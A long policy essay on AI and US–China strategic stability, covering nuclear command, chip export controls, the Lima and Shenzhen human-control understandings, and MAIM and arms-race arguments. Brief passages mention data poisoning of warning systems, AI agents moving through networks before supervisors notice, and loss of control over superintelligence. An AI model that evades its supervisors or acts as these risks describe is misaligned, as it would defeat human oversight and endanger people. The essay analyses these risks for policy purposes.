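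Chinese experts were worried about cyber threats to nuclear command before the recent advances in AI. In 2021 the Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment published a joint report on the subject. Li Bin writes in his Brookings essay that some Chinese scholars particularly fear an inadvertent launch by leaders who misread an attack on their command systems. He thinks restraint is a shared interest and calls the US–China dialogue on the subject constructive. Jiang is less satisfied, because neither government adopted the unofficial participants' points in its policy.

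Spying on a network and preparing to sabotage it can look the same from inside. Suppose Chinese technicians find American malware in a communications system during a confrontation over Taiwan. The malware may be there to read messages or to block them an hour before an attack. It may also be meant to interfere only with conventional forces that use the same system, which is the case Perkovich worries about. Finding out who is responsible and what they want could take longer than the time available in the crisis.

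Jiang adds that satellite internet has made the boundaries less clear, since hackers could affect nuclear command by attacking a satellite or a ground station. He also connects the problem to left-of-launch defence, which can include disabling missiles electronically or cutting off their controllers. Neither country trusts the other much. The United States accuses China of several hacking campaigns with "Typhoon" in their names. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022.

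AI could make such intrusions faster and more common. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Beijing and Washington were both alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that many people in industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Jiang concludes from an earlier Anthropic report that traditional cybersecurity is completely inadequate against AI agents. One company's report is weak support for so broad a claim, and governments presumably protect nuclear networks better than most. But an agent that moves quickly through connected systems might reach one with a nuclear role before the agent's supervisors noticed.

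AI in a warning system would also give hackers a new target. They could try data poisoning, manipulating the data a system learns from so that it learns the wrong thing. An attacker might want the system to overlook real missiles, but a clumsy attempt could make it report missiles that weren't there, and the attacker's own country might then be hit in retaliation.

### Where Chinese and American scholars differ

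Chinese experts describe many of the same dangers as American ones. Li reports that Chinese scholars accept that AI makes armed forces more efficient, but worry that it creates uncertainty and could accidentally escalate a crisis. Jiang calls AI a "double-edged sword" because it could make nuclear command faster and more resilient but also overload leaders with information. Li's survey concentrates on the reductionists, who already hold the narrow view, which helps explain the similarity.

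The two sides differ mainly over who is causing the danger. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) organise their argument around crisis stability and arms-race stability, as an American might. They accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons to preserve its military superiority. They argue that this could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike in a crisis, and that in peacetime it could start an arms race in AI-enabled weapons and make armaments less transparent. Jiang describes Beijing's view in similar terms in his 2026 paper, writing that the unilateralism of "specific countries", rather than the technologies themselves, makes the threats worse.

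Horowitz and colleagues think AI's effect on nuclear stability depends more on which task a military automates, how engineers design the system, and how well its operators understand it. On this view, a badly designed warning system is equally dangerous whether it is Chinese or American.

The Chinese emphasis seems fair for tracking, since the larger arsenal makes that technology threatening. It is less convincing for false alarms, which could lead either country to start a war. Ding and Jiang also recommend that China greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled combat forces. They would presumably call this a defensive response, but it is very close to what they criticise the United States for doing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA.

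The scholars also favour different remedies. Jiang writes that some Chinese experts believe a policy of no first use addresses the root of the problem, because a country that will only retaliate can have a simpler command system and less need to hurry. This is a good argument if retaliation means waiting until nuclear weapons have exploded, but if it includes launching on warning, as a Chinese general might maintain, the time pressure returns. Horowitz and colleagues concentrate on better design and training, which are useful whatever a government has promised but wouldn't help a Chinese planner who fears that the Americans have found China's missiles.

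Another Chinese approach starts from a wider definition. Cai, in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, argues that the nuclear stability of the Cold War has developed into "complex strategic stability," which covers the overall strategic relations of many countries. Her essay appeared in SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a volume of East Asian perspectives that Lora Saalman edited. Cai begins with the narrow definition in the 1990 Soviet–American statement, but she adds economic interdependence and other common interests to what keeps great powers stable. She also thinks advanced AI could itself deter threats as nuclear weapons did.

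Cai also sees AI as a possible weapon for weaker countries. A powerful country depends more heavily on its networks, so a weaker one could do it disproportionate harm in a cyber or AI conflict. AI could still help the stronger side in the tracking example, because exploiting the location of 200 missiles takes a very large arsenal, while a small team may be enough to damage a network. EastWest Institute's *The Impact of AI on Nuclear Deterrence* likewise presents AI as a chance for weaker nuclear states to reduce their disadvantage, and as a source of fear that stronger ones will increase their lead.

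If Cai's definition is right, general competition over AI can affect strategic stability even if it has no effect on nuclear weapons. An American who holds the narrow view would first want to know how the competition had affected a country's missiles, sensors or communications.

### What the presidents agreed in Lima

Li thought there was no major obstacle to agreeing that only humans should decide on nuclear use. By the time he wrote, Biden and Xi had already said nearly the same thing when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Each government published its own account of the meeting.

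Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the same English wording in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that the two leaders "stressed" the need. Such closely matched wording is unusual for these two governments.

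The two governments' accounts differed slightly on other military uses of AI. The White House added that the leaders had stressed the need to consider the risks and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." The main Chinese readout has no such sentence. A spokesperson did include one a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so the omission probably doesn't show a disagreement.

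Neither version of the sentence about nuclear weapons mentions AI. The connection comes from the surrounding text, and in the Chinese text that Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, the state news agency, the clause is part of a longer sentence about AI governance. Xinhua's short English item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control."

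The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in command and control. A government could use AI to detect an attack, judge whether it was real, rank the possible responses and carry the president's order to the missile crews, and still keep to the Lima wording as long as a human made the decision. The Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear command to an AI-assisted network is also compatible with that wording. Journalists have often described the understanding as broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times, for example, incorrectly wrote in 2026 that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

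Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the agreement a "straightforward proposition" and a place to start, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He said the long-term risk was that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

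The agreement was harder to obtain than its content suggests. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes months of reported Chinese resistance before it. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had declined to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul that year on keeping AI out of nuclear launches. When asked whether Beijing had changed its position, he said only that there had been no such agreement a year earlier and now there was one.

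### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Two years later, the Trump administration claimed a wider understanding. On 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of "SI," or super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. He said both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being ..." (Reuters, in the Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

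VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, so the public has only Bessent's descriptions of it, which differ. He also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes." Taken literally, that would cover a ship's defensive gun firing at an incoming missile, whereas the version about major operations probably would not.

The new understanding covers more than the Lima one, because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it seems to require less. In Lima, the presidents wanted humans to *control* a decision, whereas Bessent's account only requires a human to be *involved* in an operation. An officer who approves an AI-prepared plan without time to examine it is still involved. Liao told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's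 recommendations. He also said that researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He evidently regards AI-assisted hacking as a serious problem, but he didn't claim that the presidents had agreed to restrain it.

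### Easy to accept, and easy to satisfy

Both presidents had good reason to accept these principles. Jiang points out that keeping nuclear weapons under human control protects national leaders' authority by preventing other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions. Xi has concentrated power over China's armed forces, and presumably neither he nor an American president wants to share such power with an AI system.

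The principles also avoid the problem that has blocked most nuclear talks, which is that a limit on missiles would lock in whatever inequality existed between the two countries at the time. A rule that humans must decide applies equally to 620 warheads and to 3,700. It does not require either side to reveal anything or cancel a weapon, and it is as acceptable under the broad view of stability as under the narrow one.

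It would also be very hard to verify, because no instrument can show whether a leader weighed a machine's advice or simply accepted it. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty, by contrast, could measure the neutrons coming from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

The understandings partly address the dangers in warning and command by ruling out a fully automatic launch. They don't address false alarms or automation bias, because a human can still decide to launch on the basis of a machine's mistake. They also don't cover tracking. In the example, China's chance of retaliating falls from 99.7 to 12 percent even if humans make every decision on both sides. Neither understanding covers cyberattacks on nuclear command, although such an attack might lead a person to launch.

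Jiang proposes going further. He wants the two governments to discuss what "human control" means, including the measures each would take to maintain it. He also suggests that they:

- explore commitments not to hack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command, or poison their data;
- consider banning unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons, starting in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea;
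- review their own nuclear safeguards, and share practices where they can do so openly.

The ban on unmanned platforms looks the most practical. It would address a danger that Horowitz and colleagues also identified, and the platforms would be easier to give up because neither country has deployed them in large numbers. The promise not to hack is more valuable but harder to keep, because some of the systems also serve civilian or conventional military purposes. Jiang says the two sides would have to work out which of these dual-use systems to avoid. To do that precisely, China might have to tell the United States where parts of its nuclear command network are, which is the kind of information it has spent decades hiding.

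His list contains no limit on using AI to search for mobile missiles and submarines, although that use may threaten China's ability to retaliate more than any other. Such a limit would be difficult to write because the satellites and software that might find a Chinese nuclear missile can also look for conventional ones, including those that could hit American bases in a war over Taiwan. Washington is very unlikely to stop looking for those.

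## Is the race for a lead in AI itself destabilizing?

On the narrow view, a race for the lead in AI is destabilizing only if it gives a government more reason to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. An AI system that could find China's mobile missiles would do that, but one that wrote better banking software would not. On the broad view, the race can damage stability even if it has no effect on nuclear weapons, because trying to hold back the other country's technology is itself harmful to the relationship.

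American officials say the United States' lead in AI keeps the country safe. Chinese officials object to how Washington protects that lead, especially its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and remote computing.

### The American case for staying ahead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the American case several times in 2026. In June he said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

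He gave a fuller version on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that foreign models, "predominantly Chinese," were multiplying and that any AI-based attack came from them. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes him calling the laboratories "our shield against SI" and saying they will keep their lead through innovation, the best chips and "smart policy."

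Bessent didn't explain how the shield works, but a plausible mechanism is that a more capable model can find a software flaw before a weaker one can, which gives the software's users time to repair it. The lead only helps users who make the repair before it runs out. Suppose American models can find a certain kind of flaw nine months before Chinese ones can. A bank that installs the repair within a month is safe, but a hospital that takes a year is exposed for three months.

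This argument is reasonable as a point about computer security but weaker as one about stability between two governments. Criminals can use a Chinese model that has spread around the world, so some of the attacks Bessent worries about may have nothing to do with Beijing. His claim that they all come from Chinese models is also hard to believe, since Mythos, which alarmed both governments in May, is American. A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so a Chinese officer responsible for missile communications has no reason to see the American lead as purely defensive.

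In the theory of strategic stability, an advantage can make one side safer without making the situation more stable. The United States had far more nuclear bombs than the Soviet Union in 1953, and both sides still had reasons to strike first.

Bessent thinks the two countries can cooperate while they race. Ten days before the CNBC interview, he told an audience in New York that they needed to reduce shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On this account, accidents and misunderstandings are dangerous, but the race itself is acceptable as long as the United States wins it.

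### What the November chip rules do

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. According to BIS (2026), Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The measure closes a gap in the earlier controls, which didn't expressly cover renting chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that since October 2023 companies could not export advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. Bessent argued that it made no sense to ban the sale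 of chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad, according to the Brazilian report *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* in Folha de Pernambuco.

Two law firms have published detailed summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The main provisions are:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
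- The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," at one data centre or across several linked ones.
- Data centres already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Suppliers also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.
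- Chip factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if Washington has not approved or authorized the company that designed them.

Twelve million units is roughly the combined power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip therefore counts for about 16,000 units. A Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips for research without triggering this provision, but not the many thousands it would want to train a leading model.

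The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts. China can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, with a licence. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington had never enforced. So although the administration has tightened access to computing, it has removed a specific control on exporting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

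BIS also maintains that providing this kind of remote access to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past data centre deals "contestable." Companies in China and Southeast Asia may now find that Washington regards contracts they thought were lawful as violations from the start. Wang Yi asked both governments in May to keep their policies steady, and a surprise like this is a good example of what he would like to avoid.

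### The Chinese case against denial

On 17 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. He also accused it of interfering in China's trade with other countries and "unjustifiably suppressing" Chinese high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry added that the rule undermined market rules and the international trading order.

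Both ministries complained about stability, meaning the stability of semiconductor supply chains. Neither said the rule endangered China's nuclear forces, so on the narrow view their replies contain no complaint about strategic stability. The replies fit the broad view much better, especially Shen Yi's version, which covers supply chains.

Beijing had already begun to treat technology restrictions as an arms control issue. In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares it with the white papers of 1995 and 2005, which dealt with weapons and troops. The 2025 edition adds a full chapter on emerging fields, covering outer space, cyberspace, AI and technology controls. An American official would probably classify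 chip licences as trade or security policy, but the white paper includes them alongside weapons in orbit.

Chinese officials have also objected to what they think the controls are for. In September Wang defined fairness between the two countries as not seeking unilateral absolute advantage, and in May Xi and Putin opposed using AI as a tool for hegemony. Together with the replies to the chip rule, these statements form the official Chinese case that Washington disturbs the relationship by denying technology to others and seeking an advantage nobody can challenge.

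The case is quite persuasive about American aims. Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins," and his treasury secretary insists on staying ahead. The case is less convincing about who threatens whom, because Beijing's replies don't address the American worry that a data centre serving a Chinese company might also serve China's armed forces. Chinese scholars have also urged their own military to strengthen its AI-enabled forces, and a rule against seeking absolute advantage would have to apply to those forces too.

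Some Chinese experts see less strategy in the chip rule. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that Washington had issued it hastily, under domestic political pressure and amid "departmental power struggles." Some evidence supports this account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, Senate Democrats were criticising his record on exports, and other departments wrote the rule that his department issued. But even if the rule began as a quarrel between departments, it can still do strategic harm, because Chinese planners have to respond to its effects.

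### Are chip controls like missile defence?

Bessent's word "shield" invites a comparison with Golden Dome. The two disputes are alike in several ways.

Washington describes both its chip rule and its missile interceptors as defensive. Holland & Knight quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to prevent foreign actors from using computing power based on American technology to threaten the United States. Washington has given Beijing a similar explanation for the interceptors since the 1990s.

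American missile interceptors threaten China most after an American first strike. Similarly, a lead in AI would be more frightening if it helped the United States find China's missiles or break into the systems that control them. If China could neither retaliate with nuclear weapons nor match American hacking, it would be close to defenceless, whatever Washington intended.

Both measures also encourage a build-up. In KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump acknowledged this about chips, saying that if Americans won't sell them to China, "they'll make them themselves." According to Mint, Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips. Beijing is probably preparing for Washington to stop allowing these sales.

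A country of China's size would probably want its own advanced chips even without the controls, just as China began building missile silos years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. The controls may have made China's effort more urgent, but the orders Bessent describes can't show by how much.

The differences matter more for finding a remedy. An interceptor has one purpose, whereas the same chips can train a model that designs medicines, recommends videos or analyses satellite photographs. The rule's exception for recommender systems shows that even its drafters didn't want to block every use. Chip controls therefore hurt ordinary Chinese businesses in a way that missile defence does not, and Beijing has a stronger complaint about them on the broad view than on the narrow one.

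Missile defence also protects the country that builds it, while chip controls work by weakening another country. A closer nuclear parallel to chip controls might be an attempt to stop a rival from getting missiles at all. Nuclear powers have agreed to limit their own missiles, but they got something in return for each limit, whereas China gets nothing for obeying an American licensing rule.

There is also no established AI counterpart to second-strike capability. Unequal missile arsenals can be stable because a few surviving missiles may be enough to deter an attack. Nobody has shown that a country with the second-best AI is safe from the country with the best, or that some modest level of AI would be enough for deterrence. Without such a level, neither government has an obvious point at which to stop racing.

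China still has about 620 nuclear warheads. If enough of them would survive an attack and reach their targets, China can deter that attack even while it is behind in AI. Someone who holds the narrow view would therefore worry mainly about the few uses of AI that threaten those warheads and the systems that control them.

Measuring AI capability is also much harder than counting warheads. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not AI models. A laboratory can keep its best model secret, copy it in minutes, or improve it without buying more chips.

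Governments can try to count chips instead, as the November rule does. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H200s in each of ten unlinked data centres, and those centres have no other Chinese customers. Each site is below the limit, though together they have 7,000 chips. The company would find it hard to use them all to train one large model, which is presumably why the rule counts linked sites together, but it could run a great many copies of a finished one. If its engineers then find a way to do the same work with half the computing, its 7,000 chips are worth 14,000 of last year's, and no inspector could see the change from outside. (The other provisions might still catch some of these chips, depending on where the data centres are.)

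The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked for three decades partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both knew what an interceptor was and how many the other had. The United States and China don't have an equivalent unit for comparing their AI.

### Could each side threaten the other's AI projects?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) look for stability in a different kind of vulnerability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" much more broadly, for advanced AI in general.

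"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any country's attempt to dominate others through superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because the country could either overpower everyone else or lose control of the system, in which case everyone might suffer. Rivals would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it was finished, starting with spying and covert sabotage and escalating, if necessary, to bombing data centres. Knowing this, each country should hold back from the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It argues that something like it already exists, because large AI projects are easier to damage than to protect.

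The argument has several premises:

- Superintelligence is possible, and whoever controls it first may gain a decisive advantage.
- Rivals can tell that a country is getting close.
- They can disable the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
- They can do this without provoking a war that would be worse for them than the project.

A government could doubt any of these. The second is especially difficult because there is no agreed sign that a training run has become dangerous. A rival might sabotage an ordinary commercial project by acting early, or act too late because it waited for proof.

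MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear arrangement it is named after. Under mutual assured destruction, each side relies on being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither needs to hurry. MAIM requires a state to stop its rival before the rival finishes its AI project, and the means of doing so may not work afterwards, which puts pressure on both sides to act early. In Schelling's terms, a cyber weapon that can wreck a data centre is a "bad" weapon because it rewards whoever moves first. Data centres are valuable and easy to hit, much like the American bombers at overseas bases in the 1950s.

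The remedy for the bombers was to protect and disperse them, and AI developers could do the same with their sites. Suppose sabotage has an 80 percent chance of disabling any one site, independently of the others, and the project can continue if even one site survives. The attacker's chance of stopping the project then falls from 80 percent with one site to about 33 percent with five (0.8⁵) and about 11 percent with ten. If both countries did this, MAIM would stop working. Its supporters can answer that dispersed or hardened sites are expensive and slow to build, and that rivals would notice the construction. But noticing helps only if the rivals are then willing to attack a site under construction.

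The threat also becomes harder to believe as it becomes more violent. An American or Chinese president who ordered a missile strike on a data centre in the other country would be attacking a nuclear power's territory, which second-strike capability is supposed to deter. A threat of hacking is much more believable, and the two governments already accuse each other of hacking. But it might delay a project by only a few weeks, and if the malware spread to a network that also served nuclear forces, the victim could mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

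Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise many of these dangers. They recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and be more open about their projects. These precautions are sensible, but they require considerable cooperation between countries that are planning to sabotage each other. They also oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because they expect China to respond with threats or sabotage. They therefore don't accept that a larger lead is always safer.

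The Chinese replies to the chip rules don't mention MAIM, so how Beijing would receive it is partly a guess. It might appeal to China, as the weaker power, because it would offer a way to restrain American projects without matching them. But an American threat to disable Chinese laboratories would be a far harsher form of technology denial than a licensing rule. It would also be hard to reconcile with the promises Jiang Tianjiao suggests not to hack AI systems in nuclear command. Those systems are a small part of what MAIM would put at risk, but governments that have accepted sabotage in general may find it difficult to keep an exception for them.

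### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. A country would race because it expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true and rivals know it, they have strong reason to stop the leader by force, which makes the race likely to end in war.

They add two more dangers. A government in a hurry may fail to keep control of what it builds. Even if it does keep control, the people who command the system may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. So they think each country would prefer no race to winning one. They call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does.

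Some invented scores show the difference. A higher number is a better outcome for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 3 | 2 |

If the United States expects China to race, it should race too, because racing scores 2 and holding back scores 0. If it expects China to hold back, it should also hold back, because holding back scores 4 and racing scores 3. If p is the probability that China holds back, the United States has an expected score of 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. If inspections caught cheating early enough to raise the worst score from 0 to 1, holding back would be better when p is above one-half.

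The argument depends on giving a score of 3 to racing while the other side holds back. If that outcome is worth 5 instead, the United States should race whatever China does, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control, or that China couldn't do much to stop an American project, would choose 5. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a score of 5 leaves out the risks of war and loss of control.

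Fear of losing also makes restraint harder. Bessent says nothing else would matter if China won. Suppose the worst outcome is therefore worth −10 rather than 0. Even if both countries would prefer restraint, the United States would then need to be more than 92 percent sure that China was holding back before holding back itself. This is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. An American who talks about defeat this way may be sincere, but a Chinese official who hears it will conclude that Washington is very unlikely to stop.

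Critics can instead reject the premise that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Perhaps it will only make countries richer and their armies more efficient. The race would then be ordinary competition between large economies, and nobody would need to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman can accept this objection because they are arguing against people who want to race for a decisive advantage, and those people would lose their reason to race if no such advantage existed.

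Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" is nearly the premise of *The Manhattan Trap*. If Xi believed it too, he would probably have responded to the November rule with more than complaints from two ministries and a threat of unspecified countermeasures. Xi hosted Trump on the day the rule took effect. The economist He Weiwen told Global Times (2026) that the two sides had to manage their differences over the rule to prevent further deterioration. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't think the race has a final winner, or perhaps they expect to catch up. They may also take the race as seriously as Trump does but have no better response yet. Their restraint is mildly reassuring about the present, but it doesn't show how they would act if they thought an American laboratory was a few months from superintelligence.

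### Will either government slow down?

Neither government has accepted a general slowdown. Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. After the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump sounded more flexible in November, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super." He told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but he also said he would oppose regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). Bessent said the same day that there was "no turning back." KJZZ points out that nobody has explained what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. A testing standard might satisfy Trump's conditions,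 but a limit on how fast companies develop AI almost certainly wouldn't.

The evidence about Beijing is less direct. In Shenzhen Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the published accounts don't mention any proposal from him to slow it down. His government describes American attempts to slow China's progress as suppression, and Wang lists the right to development among the conditions for lasting peace. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times say the new controls won't curb the country's "steady development" in AI. A government that objects to limits from abroad in this way could still accept mutual ones, but it would want to be sure that they applied to both sides.

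US export controls make a general slowdown harder to negotiate because they are already an attempt to slow China. If Washington proposed a slowdown and kept the controls, China would be slowed by both. China might reasonably ask for better chips in return, as it has apparently asked Trump to cut 2,000 warheads before it stops building its own. Americans who value the lead would see that as helping China catch up.

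### Does the size of the lead matter?

American officials describe the US lead as large. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot," and Bessent calls the laboratories' lead "substantial." The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying China's chip industry is "probably many years behind." Both men have a reason to give large estimates, and neither offers a measurement to support them.

They also refer to different things. A country can be years behind in making chips but much closer in the quality of its models, if its companies rent foreign chips or use their own more efficiently. Bessent's remarks suggest something like this, since he thinks Chinese chips are far behind but Chinese models are already dangerous. The November rule would then be an attempt to make the gap in chips have more effect on the gap in models.

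A large lead gives the United States more time to be careful. Suppose American laboratories need six months to test a new generation of models properly, and Chinese ones don't wait. With a two-year lead, the United States would still be 18 months ahead after the delay, but with a three-month lead it would end up three months behind. So a government that believes it is far ahead can take safety measures on its own and still expect to stay ahead, while one that believes the race is close will want the other side to wait too.

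A joint freeze on AI at its present level would preserve the American advantage, so the further ahead the United States is, the more Washington should like the idea and the less Beijing should. A freeze on warheads at a ratio of six to one has the same problem. If China caught up in AI, a freeze would treat the two countries about equally, as the limits negotiated in 1990 did for Washington and Moscow, but Americans who had counted on winning would have to give up on it.

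Uncertainty about the lead makes both problems worse. A cautious American planner will assume the gap is small, and a cautious Chinese planner will assume it is large, so each can think the other is better placed to make concessions. China has no clear interest in correcting either impression. If China looks strong, Washington may decide that controls are useless, or that they need to be tighter.

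American officials say China is many years behind in AI. If they are right, the United States has room for some restraint, because a few months of extra testing would use up little of its lead. Officials who say both that the lead is large and that the country can't spare any of it may be less sure of their estimate than they suggest. They may also believe, as Trump does, that the winner takes everything, in which case no lead would feel large enough.

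## Can the two governments agree on AI without a shared definition of stability?

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and again in New York in September 2026. The Geneva talks produced little except two press statements. Within a week of the New York talks, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They were no closer to a common definition of strategic stability in 2026 than in 2024, so something else must explain the different outcomes.

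### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva talks grew out of the meeting between Biden and Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

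China's foreign ministry gave a blander account the next day. It called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, and said both sides recognised AI's risks and opportunities. According to the ministry, the Chinese delegation argued for the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and firmly objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both accounts indicate that export controls came up, but they differ on how seriously the Chinese side took the risks.

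An American with the narrow view of stability would see the complaint about export controls as off topic, but on the broad view it is central. In this sense the two definitions did hinder the Geneva talks, although the officials weren't discussing nuclear weapons.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations for what happened. One is that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap." A country that is behind has good reason to look closely at any limit the leader proposes, and this suspicion has an old precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it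 looked like an attempt to cement American dominance.

Sullivan's other explanation is that Beijing thought less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. American companies were racing to build it, while Beijing wanted Chinese companies to put AI into factories and into products such as robots. Losing control of an extremely capable system therefore seemed abstract to Chinese officials. The difference in priorities also gave them a fairly strong argument that if only the Americans are trying to build such a system, the Americans should be the ones to stop.

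Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is so uninterested. He notes that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained about their lack of computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. He thinks China is behind because it is unable to get ahead, rather than because it doesn't want to.

If Chinese officials thought the danger was theoretical, real incidents might change their minds. If they feared a trap, the Americans would do better to propose something that limited nobody. In 2026 there were real incidents, and the Americans made that kind of proposal.

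### What changed in 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem particularly interested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Before Trump's May visit to Beijing, officials quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, because they regarded the race as winner-takes-all.

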